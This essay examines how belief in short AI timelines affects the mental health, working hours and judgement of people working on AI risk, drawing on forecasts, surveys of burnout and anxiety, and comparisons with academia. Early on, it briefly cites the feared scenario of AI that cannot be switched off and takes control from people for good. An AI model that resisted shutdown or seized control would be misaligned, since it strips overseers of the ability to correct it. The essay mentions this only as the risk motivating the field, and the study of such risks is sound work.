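# The psychological costs of urgency in work on AI risk

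## What does urgency mean in work on AI risk?

Work on AI risk is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People in the field worry most about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and how to notice when they don't. Policy staff in governments and charities draft rules for the companies that build the systems. Campaigners petition and protest, some for a complete halt. The field also includes employees of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who work on safety or have come to worry about what they are building. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and carry out the actions that do the most good.

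Many people who work on AI risk have short timelines, the field's term for the expectation that AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive within a few years. Perceived urgency is the further belief that little time remains for one's own work to affect an outcome of great importance. How this belief affects a person's health, working hours and judgement is a separate question from whether it is true, because believing a forecast can harm someone's health or leave it unaffected, whether or not the forecast is correct.

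The belief affects ordinary decisions. For Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a reporter joined a couple of dozen people at a picnic in a park that the organiser had picked because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. One guest had turned down a software job at nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at an AI safety charity that pays a third as much. Another was having doubts about starting a PhD. Everyone the reporter spoke to was rearranging or speeding up their plans, but the picnic was advertised as a discussion of slowing AI down, so it was unlikely to attract people who felt no hurry.

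### From a forecast to a personal demand

Luisa Rodriguez lays out most of the reasoning behind such choices in *It's still up to us in 2027*. She hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and is speaking to listeners who already think superintelligence may be a year or two away. She argues that AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, when they would have models that are smarter than people in every way, do not do what people want, and cannot be switched off. 2027 might then be the last year in which people who do not run an AI company can make a difference. She would like to spend it working normal hours and thinking about a second child, but has decided not to because she doubts she could live with herself afterwards.

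Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI that could kill everyone, or take control from people for good, may arrive within a few years.
2. The loss would take in everyone now alive and everyone who might have lived later.
3. Few people work on preventing it, so one more person counts for something.
4. Once such AI exists, further human work will change little.
5. An hour of work now is therefore worth more than an hour later.
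6. So a person who sees this should take hours from sleep, family, savings and study, and work them now.

If we accept the claims about the world, the comparison between an hour of work now and an hour later follows fairly well. The personal demand requires several further assumptions, mostly about the person herself, which people tend to make without stating them.

Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, disputes the idea that more hours mean more progress. In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he calls constant grinding a naive version of trying for maximum performance and compares it to running every moment of a race at top speed. How output changes with hours is an empirical question that a forecast about AI can't settle.

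People also justify overwork by assuming that the exhaustion will come after the window for useful work has closed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of overwork produces 20% more than an ordinary year, but the exhaustion that follows removes half of the next year's output. If the window closes at the end of the first year, the person gains the extra 20% and loses nothing. If it stays open, they end up behind by 30% of a year's output. On these numbers, overwork raises expected output only if the chance of the window closing within the year is above 60%. Anyone who justifies a sacrifice by the deadline therefore needs to estimate how likely the deadline is, and saying that it might be next year doesn't provide that estimate.

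The value of an hour's work depends on how much it reduces the risk, as well as on the size of the stakes. About eight billion people are alive. If an hour of someone's work lowered the chance of extinction by one part in a billion, it would save eight lives in expectation, and taking an evening off would seem very wrong. At one part in a trillion, it would take 125 hours to save one life in expectation, which is still a great deal of good but no longer makes every evening off seem wrong. Nobody has measured the figure for any particular person, and for some work it may be negative, since research meant to make AI safer can also help companies build stronger models. Rodriguez says in the interview that part of her guilt comes from a sense of being special, and that realistically a few extra hours in a given week will not determine whether things go well.

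The argument also rests on a moral premise, that a large enough good creates a duty with no upper limit. Many people who accept the rest of the argument would reject this premise. Greenberg asks whether a person who works less than 80 hours a week is really violating a moral requirement. Without some limit, the duty can never be fulfilled. One person in the field told Greenberg's survey team that "no amount of work registers as enough".

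The claim that few people work on AI risk may also be out of date, because the events that shorten people's timelines also bring in recruits. Someone who starts in late 2026 joins a larger field than someone who started five years earlier. The newcomer's work can still be useful, but the field's growth weakens the idea that the outcome depends on whether one person works through the weekend.

Elliot Callender, a protest organiser at the San Francisco picnic, applies this reasoning to crossing the street. He told Marketplace that he now steps onto a crosswalk while cars are still coming, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit, and that it would not be worth it if he had much more time left. If a collision means death and every second of life counts equally, the risk shortens his expected remaining life by one hundred-millionth. That is less than ten seconds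 if he has under about 32 years to live, so he is right on his own assumptions. But the risk figure is a guess. If the true chance is ten times higher, the habit makes sense only for someone who expects to live less than about three more years.

### How far the forecasts differ

A lot therefore depends on the date, and informed people disagree about it by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gives the median forecasts of two members of the same small forecasting group for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, they had said late 2029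 and early 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected at almost the same time, between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

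An automated coder is a much smaller achievement than that, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of help from AI. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", probably in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That requires more ability than the institute's definition does, yet the date is decades earlier.

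There are reasons for caution about the November figures. The AI Futures Project, which produced them, had itself been surprised. In August it reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before, and even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. Either the world changed quickly or the model was poor, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the new modelling may also contain errors. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), while OpenAI published richer data of its own and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The magazine adds that the most alarmed people form a small, closely connected circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names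 suggests. Even within that circle, most expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others have begun to treat this possibility as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. He is writing about strategy for the whole field, but the same test applies to a person's plans for their savings and health.

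Forecasters who give later dates, though, have tended to underestimate recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years off and now says 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the matter seriously. Public statements of urgency are therefore an imperfect guide to private belief. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and found that every group has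 shortened its estimates and none seems especially reliable. A person can find competent forecasters who support assuming that two years remain, and others who support assuming twenty.

A forecast of this kind also depends on what people do. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, but many campaigners are trying to cause such a slowdown.

Some of the concern comes from inside the companies. Shapira notes in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026) that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers have signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. Signing is easy, and a person may want a slower pace without believing in a two-year deadline, so the letter is better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how urgent its signatories consider it. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, and on 9 September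 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) credit his resignation with a surge of public attention to the risk.

### High stakes, fear of death and hopelessness

Urgency is easily confused with other states of mind that trouble the same people, but high stakes alone do not produce it. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is the worst thing that could happen, but expects it no sooner than 2070, can reasonably take a long degree, raise children and sleep eight hours a night. Rest begins to seem like time taken from the work only when people believe they have little time left to act.

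Fear of death concerns the loss of one's own life or the lives of people one loves, and it requires no view about one's work. In 2023, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field published *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, and one reader who replied felt fear and guilt without having a project to hurry. This parent had learned of the danger only after the birth of a second child, could see nothing to do for the children, and could not stop thinking about it.

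Hopelessness, the belief that one's work will not change the outcome, conflicts with urgency. A person who feels urgency must think there is still time to change the outcome, and Rodriguez is careful to tell her listeners that the fight is not hopeless. Yet the same person can alternate between the two, or even feel both at once. In his 2022 post "Death with Dignity", for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats defeat as nearly certain and still urges people to work. Hopelessness also occurs without any deadline, in someone who thinks the problem cannot be solved however fast people work.

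The psychotherapist's sketches of typical clients show how differently these beliefs affect people. "Alex" quits a job in anti-ageing research because AI will make it irrelevant, and wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth. "Bella" cannot find out whether she has one year or five, and feels that nothing she does matters either way. "Dmitry", an undergraduate, thinks about AI safety or works on it all the time until he can no longer work at all. Of the three, Dmitry most clearly responds to urgency by working longer hours. A questionnaire that measured only whether AI causes them distress would not distinguish between them.

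### Burnout, strain and anxiety

What happened to Dmitry is called burnout, a term people use loosely. The psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire is the standard research instrument, describes three dimensions of burnout: exhaustion, a cynical or detached attitude to the work, and a reduced sense of being effective at it. By that standard, a researcher who is tired but still cares about the work and does it well has only one of the three. The World Health Organization lists the same features in its classification of diseases and attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that the person has not managed successfully. It classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition, and applies the term only to work.

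That last restriction fits this field badly. A student who reads about AI risk all night has no employer, and a researcher who fears for her children may keep worrying about AI at home even when she isn't working. Everyday usage is broader still. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg takes "burnout" to cover anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function, and a person who ticks "burnout" on a survey may mean any of these.

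"Anxiety" can also mean either a feeling or a diagnosed disorder. The feeling is an ordinary response to a threat, and it would be odd for someone who believes that AI may kill everyone never to feel it. For a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control, have symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep, and experience clinically significant distress or impairment. Clinician and client may disagree about whether worry about AI is excessive because they disagree about how large the threat is. Bella's therapist, for example, treats her fear as irrational, and she comes away more anxious and feeling misunderstood.

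Chronic strain falls between a passing feeling and a diagnosis. It is lasting stress that leaves a person able to work but unable to rest properly. Rodriguez, reporting what therapists who treat people in the field told her, describes something close to it, a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". It is easy to miss because the work still gets done. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026), a newcomer trying to break into the field, describes having long taken the signs of a problem for failures of discipline. The post warns others against the same neglect, and makataomu put off writing it for about six months, partly because timelines seemed short.

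## How common is distress among people who do this work?

Other people rarely notice chronic strain, so surveys are the main way to find out how common it is. Before his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk (including risk from AI), on animal welfare, or on building the effective altruism community. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people quit partway. Rodriguez (2026) puts the number at about 80 in her written summary of the episode. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

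The team asked whether the work caused psychological difficulties, how serious they were, what form they took and what had helped. Respondents ticked the problems they had on a list, and the median respondent ticked six.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
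| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

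Yet Greenberg says that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez was surprised and asked whether the questionnaires might have missed something. He answered that those two diagnoses cover only some of the ways people can struggle. He does not say in the interview how many respondents met the criteria. The finding fits the picture of chronic strain, but it may also be partly a result of whom the team asked, because people whose depression has become severe may have stopped working and so dropped out of the group.

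### How far to trust the figures

A list prompts people to report things they would not otherwise have mentioned. When the team asked an open question about the challenges of the work, only about 9% brought up fear of death, while 22% ticked it on the list. About 13% wrote about loneliness or trouble with other people, while around 30% ticked each of those items. A tick also doesn't show how bad a problem is, so someone with six mild complaints counts towards six of the percentages, while someone whose marriage is ending over the work may count towards one.

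Some items are also broad. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness with depression because the two so often occur together, so the 29% may include cheerful people who think the AI problem is insoluble and depressed people who have no particular view about AI.

Even if the respondents were a random sample, 80 answers would leave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The true figure for burnout could then be as low as 48% or as high as 70%, and a second survey might well rank the five most common problems differently.

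A bigger problem is that the respondents were not a random sample. They chose whether to answer, and someone who has had a hard year has more reason to fill in a survey about psychological difficulties than someone who has not. The size of this effect depends on how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and Greenberg does not give that number in the interview. Suppose 400 people saw it and 80 answered. About 54 of the 80 would have had trouble switching off. If everyone who ignored the invitation switches off easily, the true share with trouble is 14%. If none of them do, it is 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey has no data that would narrow the range.

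Surveys could also underestimate distress, because people who burned out badly enough to quit no longer do the work, and the most overworked may not have had time for a questionnaire.

A couple of respondents raised a different objection, that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health offered no answer for people whose mental health had improved. They said working on the problem had relieved their hopelessness. Others wrote that their anxiety fell once they started doing something, however small. The scale started at "no difficulty", so the results show the psychological costs of the work but not its benefits.

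The survey has two further limits as evidence about urgency. Greenberg and Rodriguez discuss the results for all the causes together, so an animal advocate upset by what happens on farms today counts the same as an AI researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2028. They also describe no question that separates a belief that time is short from the other burdens of the work. Difficulty switching off is probably the sign of urgency to look for, but it is also common in jobs with no such deadline, such as early-career academia. The respondent who felt that no amount of work was enough explained that the need in the world is "effectively unlimited", which would be just as true if AI were a century away.

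### Surveys of effective altruists

Several older surveys asked people in effective altruism (EA) about their mental health, and the results depend heavily on whom the organisers invited. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports on a survey meant only for people who were already struggling, and it excludes four early responses from people who were not. Of the 322 who answered the main question, 66% said they could use support with anxiety, 60% with depression and 49% with burnout. These percentages show which problems are most common among those already struggling, so they shouldn't be quoted as rates for the whole movement.

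Burnout was less common in that group than among Greenberg's respondents, even though his respondents did not have to be struggling to take part. The wording probably explains some of the difference. In 2021 people ticked burnout if they could use support with it, whereas Greenberg describes his 59% as having had "some experience" of it. Someone who had burned out and since recovered could therefore be counted in Greenberg's figure but not in the 2021 one.

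In 2018 Danica Willbanks surveyed 303 effective altruists. According to *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, 45% had been formally diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, and 71% either had a diagnosis or suspected they should have one. National rates of mental disorder in the countries where the movement is present do not exceed about 25%. The analyst concluded that there was certainly some selection, but could not tell whether people with disorders were more likely to join the movement or to answer the survey.

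The 45% doesn't necessarily conflict with Greenberg's finding that few people had a disorder. Willbanks asked which conditions people had ever been diagnosed with, while Greenberg described two disorders that respondents seemed to have at the time. Someone who was diagnosed with depression at 19 and is well at 30 would count only toward Willbanks's figure.

The analyst also tested whether people who were more involved in effective altruism had worse mental health, using 20 regressions with different measures of involvement and illness. In 17 of them, the more involved people had somewhat better mental health, but none of the 20 results was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that the movement makes its members ill. It provides little evidence about people who work on AI risk, which was only one of the movement's concerns in 2018.

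*2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* (Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas, 2023) covers about 187 people who answered an open invitation to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018, and 58% rated their mental health as good or better. The most common complaint, reported by 55%, was trouble with concentration, attention and focus. The organisers had advertised heavily in groups with an interest in mental health, and they warn that the results cannot be used to estimate how common anything is in the EA community as a whole.

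The annual EA Survey avoids much of this problem, since people take it for reasons mostly unrelated to their mental health. It also let people report a benefit. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that 36.8% of respondents thought their experiences with effective altruism had improved their mental health, 36.0% saw no effect, and 16.4% thought their experiences had worsened it. Only 2.8% said their mental health had greatly decreased. Across the movement as a whole, then, more than twice as many respondents reported a benefit as reported harm.

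Highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to report an improvement, and also more likely to report a decline, which the average doesn't show. People who have built their careers around AI risk are often highly engaged, so both responses are probably more common among them. Sleegers and Moss also found that 84.1% of respondents expected to be involved in the movement three years later. Many of the 45% who told Greenberg's team they had considered cutting back or leaving may therefore never do so, although staying in a movement is different from staying in a job.

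The 2022 figures, however, may be out of date. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* says that matters may have changed since the community surveys because of growing concern about existential risk and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. AI timelines have also shortened since then, which is a reason to expect that the answers of people who work on AI risk have changed more than most. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, carried out a new community-wide survey in early 2026. According to *How Are EAs Really Doing?* (Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre, 2026), the survey would look for the main obstacles to members' wellbeing and performance, with results due in April or May.

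### Evidence on AI safety alone

One survey in Australia and New Zealand covered only people pursuing careers in AI safety. According to an automatic summary attached to *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel…*, two thirds of respondents often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected, and 83% at least sometimes felt negative emotions such as self-doubt.

The figure for loneliness is about twice Greenberg's, but this doesn't show that AI safety is twice as lonely as the other causes. The word "sometimes" covers people who feel cut off once a month and would not have ticked loneliness on a list of problems. Location may also matter. Most of the field's employers are in San Francisco, London and a few other cities, so a researcher in Perth may be lonely because there are few colleagues nearby. One recommendation from the Australian and New Zealand results was to create more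 local jobs and mentoring. People in most demanding careers would probably also admit to sometimes feeling self-doubt.

In *Survey*, García (2024) set out to study the psychological effects of long-term engagement with AI, particularly in the AI safety community. She turned the results into an infographic for a course, as she explains in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Her questionnaire was open to anyone working in AI development, research or policy, and to anyone concerned about AI's possible effects on society. Results from a mixture of engineers, safety researchers and worried members of the public can't show how common distress is in any one of those groups. "Long-term engagement with AI" could also mean years of using the technology or years of fearing it.

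Therapists can describe problems that a questionnaire leaves out. The therapists whom Rodriguez consulted told her about clients who no longer get on with some of their closest friends because they disagree about, for example, whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company such as OpenAI. Some clients struggle over whether to have children or save for retirement. Others, after longer in the field, go from a low-grade sense of emergency to a cycle of working flat out, neglecting themselves and crashing. Another 80,000 Hours episode, with the therapist Hannah Boettcher, covers some of the same troubles, including burnout, perfectionism, and the feeling that morality demands more than a person can give.

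We can conclude from these accounts that such problems occur, but not how often. Therapists meet only the people who look for help, and two therapists with full diaries could be seeing every severe case in a small field or a tenth of them. The therapists told Rodriguez that hopelessness grows as people realise how hard the problem is, but fewer than a third of Greenberg's respondents ticked it, even with depression included. A single survey also can't establish that alarm comes first and burnout later. Testing that would require following the same people for several years.

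### How much work does the field lose?

Greenberg's team asked people whether their problems made them less effective, but he reports no figure for how much work they lost. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Fable 5, one of Anthropic's AI models, to estimate how much productivity AI safety loses to mental health problems. The estimate was roughly 6–7% of the field's output, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between about 3% and 13%. The writer said they had only skimmed the model's report, but thought the conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

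This number is not a measurement, but we can check whether it is plausible. Suppose the field matches Greenberg's sample, in which 52% reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and everyone else loses nothing. An overall loss of 6.5% would then require each affected person to lose about 12.5% of their output, or five hours of a 40-hour week. That is believable for someone who sleeps badly and can't concentrate, though "moderately" could equally well mean two hours or ten.

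Willbanks's respondents reported that in the two weeks before the 2018 survey they worked 16,737 hours between them and missed 1,758 because of mental health problems, or 9.5% of the combined total. This is higher than the model's central estimate, but 45% of the respondents had a diagnosis, and the rate in the movement as a whole may be much lower. If it were 25%, the top of the national range, and missed hours fell in proportion, the loss would be about 5%. On the other hand, the 1,758 hours leave out time when people worked slowly or badly. The analyst also warns that individual answers varied widely and that readers should not take the averages at face value.

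A third check uses research on depression in general. *Survey to promote EA mental health* cites a finding that people with depression lose 5.6 hours of productive time a week for health reasons, compared with 1.5 hours for people without it, a difference of 4.1 hours. If all of the 29% who ticked hopelessness or depression in Greenberg's survey had depression, the extra loss would average 1.2 hours a week per respondent, or 3% of a 40-hour week. Greenberg saw few disorders, so most of them probably did not have depression, and 3% is too high for depression alone. The estimate also leaves out any time that everyone else loses to burnout, anxiety and poor sleep.

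Rethink Wellbeing gives larger figures. It claims that unmet mental health needs could reduce productivity by up to 35%, and that people who took its course reported gains equal to about eight extra working hours a week. Because it runs the course, it has an interest in high figures. The participants had also signed up for help, so they presumably had more to gain than the average person in the field. The 35% figure is an upper limit that describes the worst affected.

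Jennings and colleagues found that their respondents had worked nearly 15 fewer hours a week than they had planned, and many attributed most of the shortfall to their mental wellbeing or other internal causes. But planned hours are a poor baseline for measuring lost work, because someone who plans a 65-hour week and works 50 has fallen 15 hours short while still working longer than most people. People who feel urgency are especially likely to plan such weeks.

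These checks make it plausible that poor mental health reduces the field's output by between a few per cent and a tenth, but they can't support a figure as exact as 6–7%. These figures also include poor mental health from any cause, so a researcher who has had depression since school counts the same as one who was well until she started reading about AI.

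## Is belief in a short deadline the cause?

Every problem in these surveys could arise in someone who has no deadline in mind. Insecure jobs make people anxious, and so does doubt about whether their work can succeed. The field may attract people who would worry a lot in any career. High stakes may also drive people to work hard and upset them, whatever deadline they expect. Several of these explanations could be partly true, and some overlap with urgency, since people sometimes take an insecure job because they think there is no time for a secure one.

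### The comparison with academia

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who does not work in AI safety compared the results of Greenberg's survey with figures for PhD students and postdocs, which the commenter had found using GPT. The two groups looked similar. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety blame the importance of their work partly because that explanation is flattering. A more ordinary possibility is that the field has the same long hours, weak boundaries, status competition and perfectionism as other ambitious professions. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* takes a similar view of effective altruism, and mentions dentists, librarians and restaurant workers as other people whose jobs can affect their wellbeing.

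But the academic studies measured different things from Greenberg's. The commenter compared the 68% of Greenberg's respondents who had trouble switching off with a 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students by the journal Nature, in which 78% ranked work–life balance among their five main concerns. About half of those students reported a long-hours culture at their university, and a quarter worked 51 to 60 hours a week. Having to work long hours is a different problem from being unable to stop thinking about work after going home.

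The figures for leaving are also hard to compare. Among Greenberg's respondents, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological difficulties. When Nature surveyed more than 7,600 postdocs in June and July 2020, 51% had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. That was during the first months of the pandemic, and six in ten respondents thought it had worsened their career prospects. In PNN's *Nearly half of PhD students have an increased risk*, a survey by the Dutch network of PhD candidates, 41.6% had considered quitting, but only 12.8% gave mental health as a reason, while 24% gave doubts about science. AI safety therefore looks slightly better than academia when compared with the postdocs, but much worse when compared with the Dutch students.

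For depression and anxiety, the commenter relied on *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021). It combined 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Across nine studies of 15,626 students, 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. The studies counted students who scored above a threshold on a questionnaire, a stricter test than ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list, as 54% of Greenberg's respondents did. But Satinsky and colleagues warn that such questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as a clinical interview would.

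Greenberg's finding that very few of his respondents seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder is probably the best one to compare with these academic figures. If "very few" means 5% or 10%, his respondents were in better mental health than the average PhD student. They may still have been under more strain that fell short of a disorder, but the academic studies did not measure that.

A larger review found higher rates among academics and also showed how much the results depend on who answers. Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, combined data on 138,446 people, nearly all of them PhD students. About 30% had elevated symptoms of depression, and about the same share had elevated symptoms of anxiety. Depressive symptoms were two to three times as common as among people of the same age in the general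 population, and anxiety symptoms were three to five times as common.

Most of the studies used convenience samples, made up of volunteers who were easy to reach. Symptom severity in these samples averaged about 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, nearly 18 points higher than in studies that invited a random sample or everyone in a population. Greenberg's survey also used volunteers, so it would be fairer to compare it with other surveys of volunteers. Even then, a close match would mean little, because results varied widely between studies. Dreisoerner and colleagues calculate that a new study could plausibly find elevated distress in anywhere from 0.2% to 71% of early-career researchers.

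### Insecure jobs

One commenter on the forum accepted that the two groups were similarly distressed but drew the opposite conclusion. Academia pays badly, produces more PhDs than it can employ and offers little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, something else must be harming them, and the commenter suggested that it was the work on catastrophic risk.

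This argument depends on jobs in AI safety being secure, and evidence collected in a further comment suggests that many are not. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, though the true number may be a few thousand. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many last only 9 to 12 weeks or 3 to 5 months, after which the fellow has to apply for an extension, a grant or a job.

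These numbers aren't directly comparable, because several people can hold the same fellowship place in succession, while a job may last for years. If 2,250 people each spent 12 weeks of a year on a full-time fellowship, about 520 would be on one at any given time. That is roughly half the estimated number of jobs, so temporary work would still be a large part of the field.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, illustrates the competition. It accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and 4–7% more recently. About three quarters of its fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which in 2024 required them to win an outside grant. MATS tracked 18 fellows for five months after one such extension. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed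 the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs.

Eighteen people are too few to describe the field, and another figure from the same comment suggests more stability. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. We don't know whether the rest went on to permanent jobs, short grants or a different field. Nobody has published a count of how many people in AI safety have secure employment, so neither side can establish its premise.

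There is better evidence that uncertain prospects can trouble people. Satinsky and colleagues found studies linking mental health problems among PhD students to uncertain career prospects, money worries and stress about productivity. A fellow with eight weeks of funding left has the same worries, and would have them even if AI were a century away. People with permanent posts at AI companies would not have these worries, so if they are just as distressed, insecurity can't explain all of the distress.

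Urgency can also cause job insecurity. The guest at the San Francisco picnic who turned down a software job for a fellowship might have taken the job if they had thought there were twenty years left. If that person now lies awake worrying about rent, both the short contract and the belief in a short deadline are causes. Organisations may also prefer 12-week programmes because they think a four-year PhD would take too long. A study that compared only people with the same job security would miss this part of urgency's effect.

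### The kind of person the field attracts

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg says he has been a worrier all his life. When he was younger, his thoughts made it hard to enjoy a weekend. If the field mostly attracts worriers, surveys of it would show high rates of anxiety even if the work harmed nobody. The high rate of diagnosed disorders in Willbanks's 2018 survey fits this explanation, though it may only reflect who chose to answer.

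A good test is whether people were already distressed before they joined. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to academia, using official records of psychiatric prescriptions for every PhD student in Sweden instead of questionnaires. Before starting their PhDs, the students used psychiatric medication about as often as similar people with a master's degree. Their use rose after they started and was 40% higher by the fifth year, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Sharp Increase in Psychiatric Medication Among PhD Students*, which reports that the data cover more than 20,000 students.

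Lund University's *PhD studies may trigger mental health problems* reports that medication use fell notably after five years, about the average length of a PhD in the sample. The researchers concluded that the main cause was probably the studies, not the type of person who starts a PhD. Swedish PhD students are usually salaried employees, so low pay and the lack of a contract are unlikely to explain much of the earlier rise. However, prescriptions are an imperfect measure, because students may start treatment for an old problem once they can see a doctor more easily, and people under chronic strain often get no prescription.

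Students' mental health history still mattered. Those who had received mental health care in the past, but were not taking medication when they started, were more likely than others to need medication during the PhD. A demanding environment can do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable. Greenberg similarly expects hypervigilance to be common among worriers who work on existential risk, but also among people who are not usually prone to it.

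Studies of personal traits are harder to interpret. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found that students with more depression and anxiety tended to work longer hours and to be lonelier, more perfectionistic and more convinced that they were impostors. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* found that impostor feelings correlated strongly with anxiety, depression and loneliness among about 1,225 doctoral students. Self-doubt may make people depressed, but depression also makes people doubt themselves, and a harsh supervisor could cause both.

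Another possibility is that anxious people in AI safety find alarming forecasts more convincing, or read more of them. Anxiety would then be correlated with belief in short timelines even if the belief did not contribute to the anxiety.

### Hopelessness

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a forum post about mental health in the field, claims that burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope, not overwork. It argues that people become miserable because they expect their work to fail and believe they will die if it does. The post's main evidence is that its author knows many people who took weeks or months off and had exactly the same problem when they returned. If they had only been tired, the rest should have helped.

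That is a reasonable argument against simple tiredness, but it doesn't show that hopelessness was the cause, because time off can fail for other reasons. Someone whose problem is a 70-hour job may feel well on holiday and burn out again on returning to it. Someone who feels urgency may not rest on holiday at all, and comes back with two months less before the deadline.

Greenberg's results also count against the word "usually". Twice as many of his respondents reported burnout as ticked hopelessness or depression, so even if everyone in the smaller group also reported burnout, about half of the people with burnout ticked neither hopelessness nor depression. His burnout figure includes past experience, so some of them may have been hopeless when they burned out and recovered since.

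The post acknowledges that depression can also cause hopelessness, and suggests two ways to tell which came first. Someone who feels hopeless about most plans, including ones unrelated to AI, probably has a mood problem that affects how they see everything. And if they look back and find that they gave AI safety poor odds for years while feeling fine, poor odds alone are unlikely to explain why they feel bad now. The second test would work for urgency too, since someone can ask whether their sleep got worse before or after they started to expect AI by 2028. But memory is unreliable, and people who are depressed may remember the past as worse than it was.

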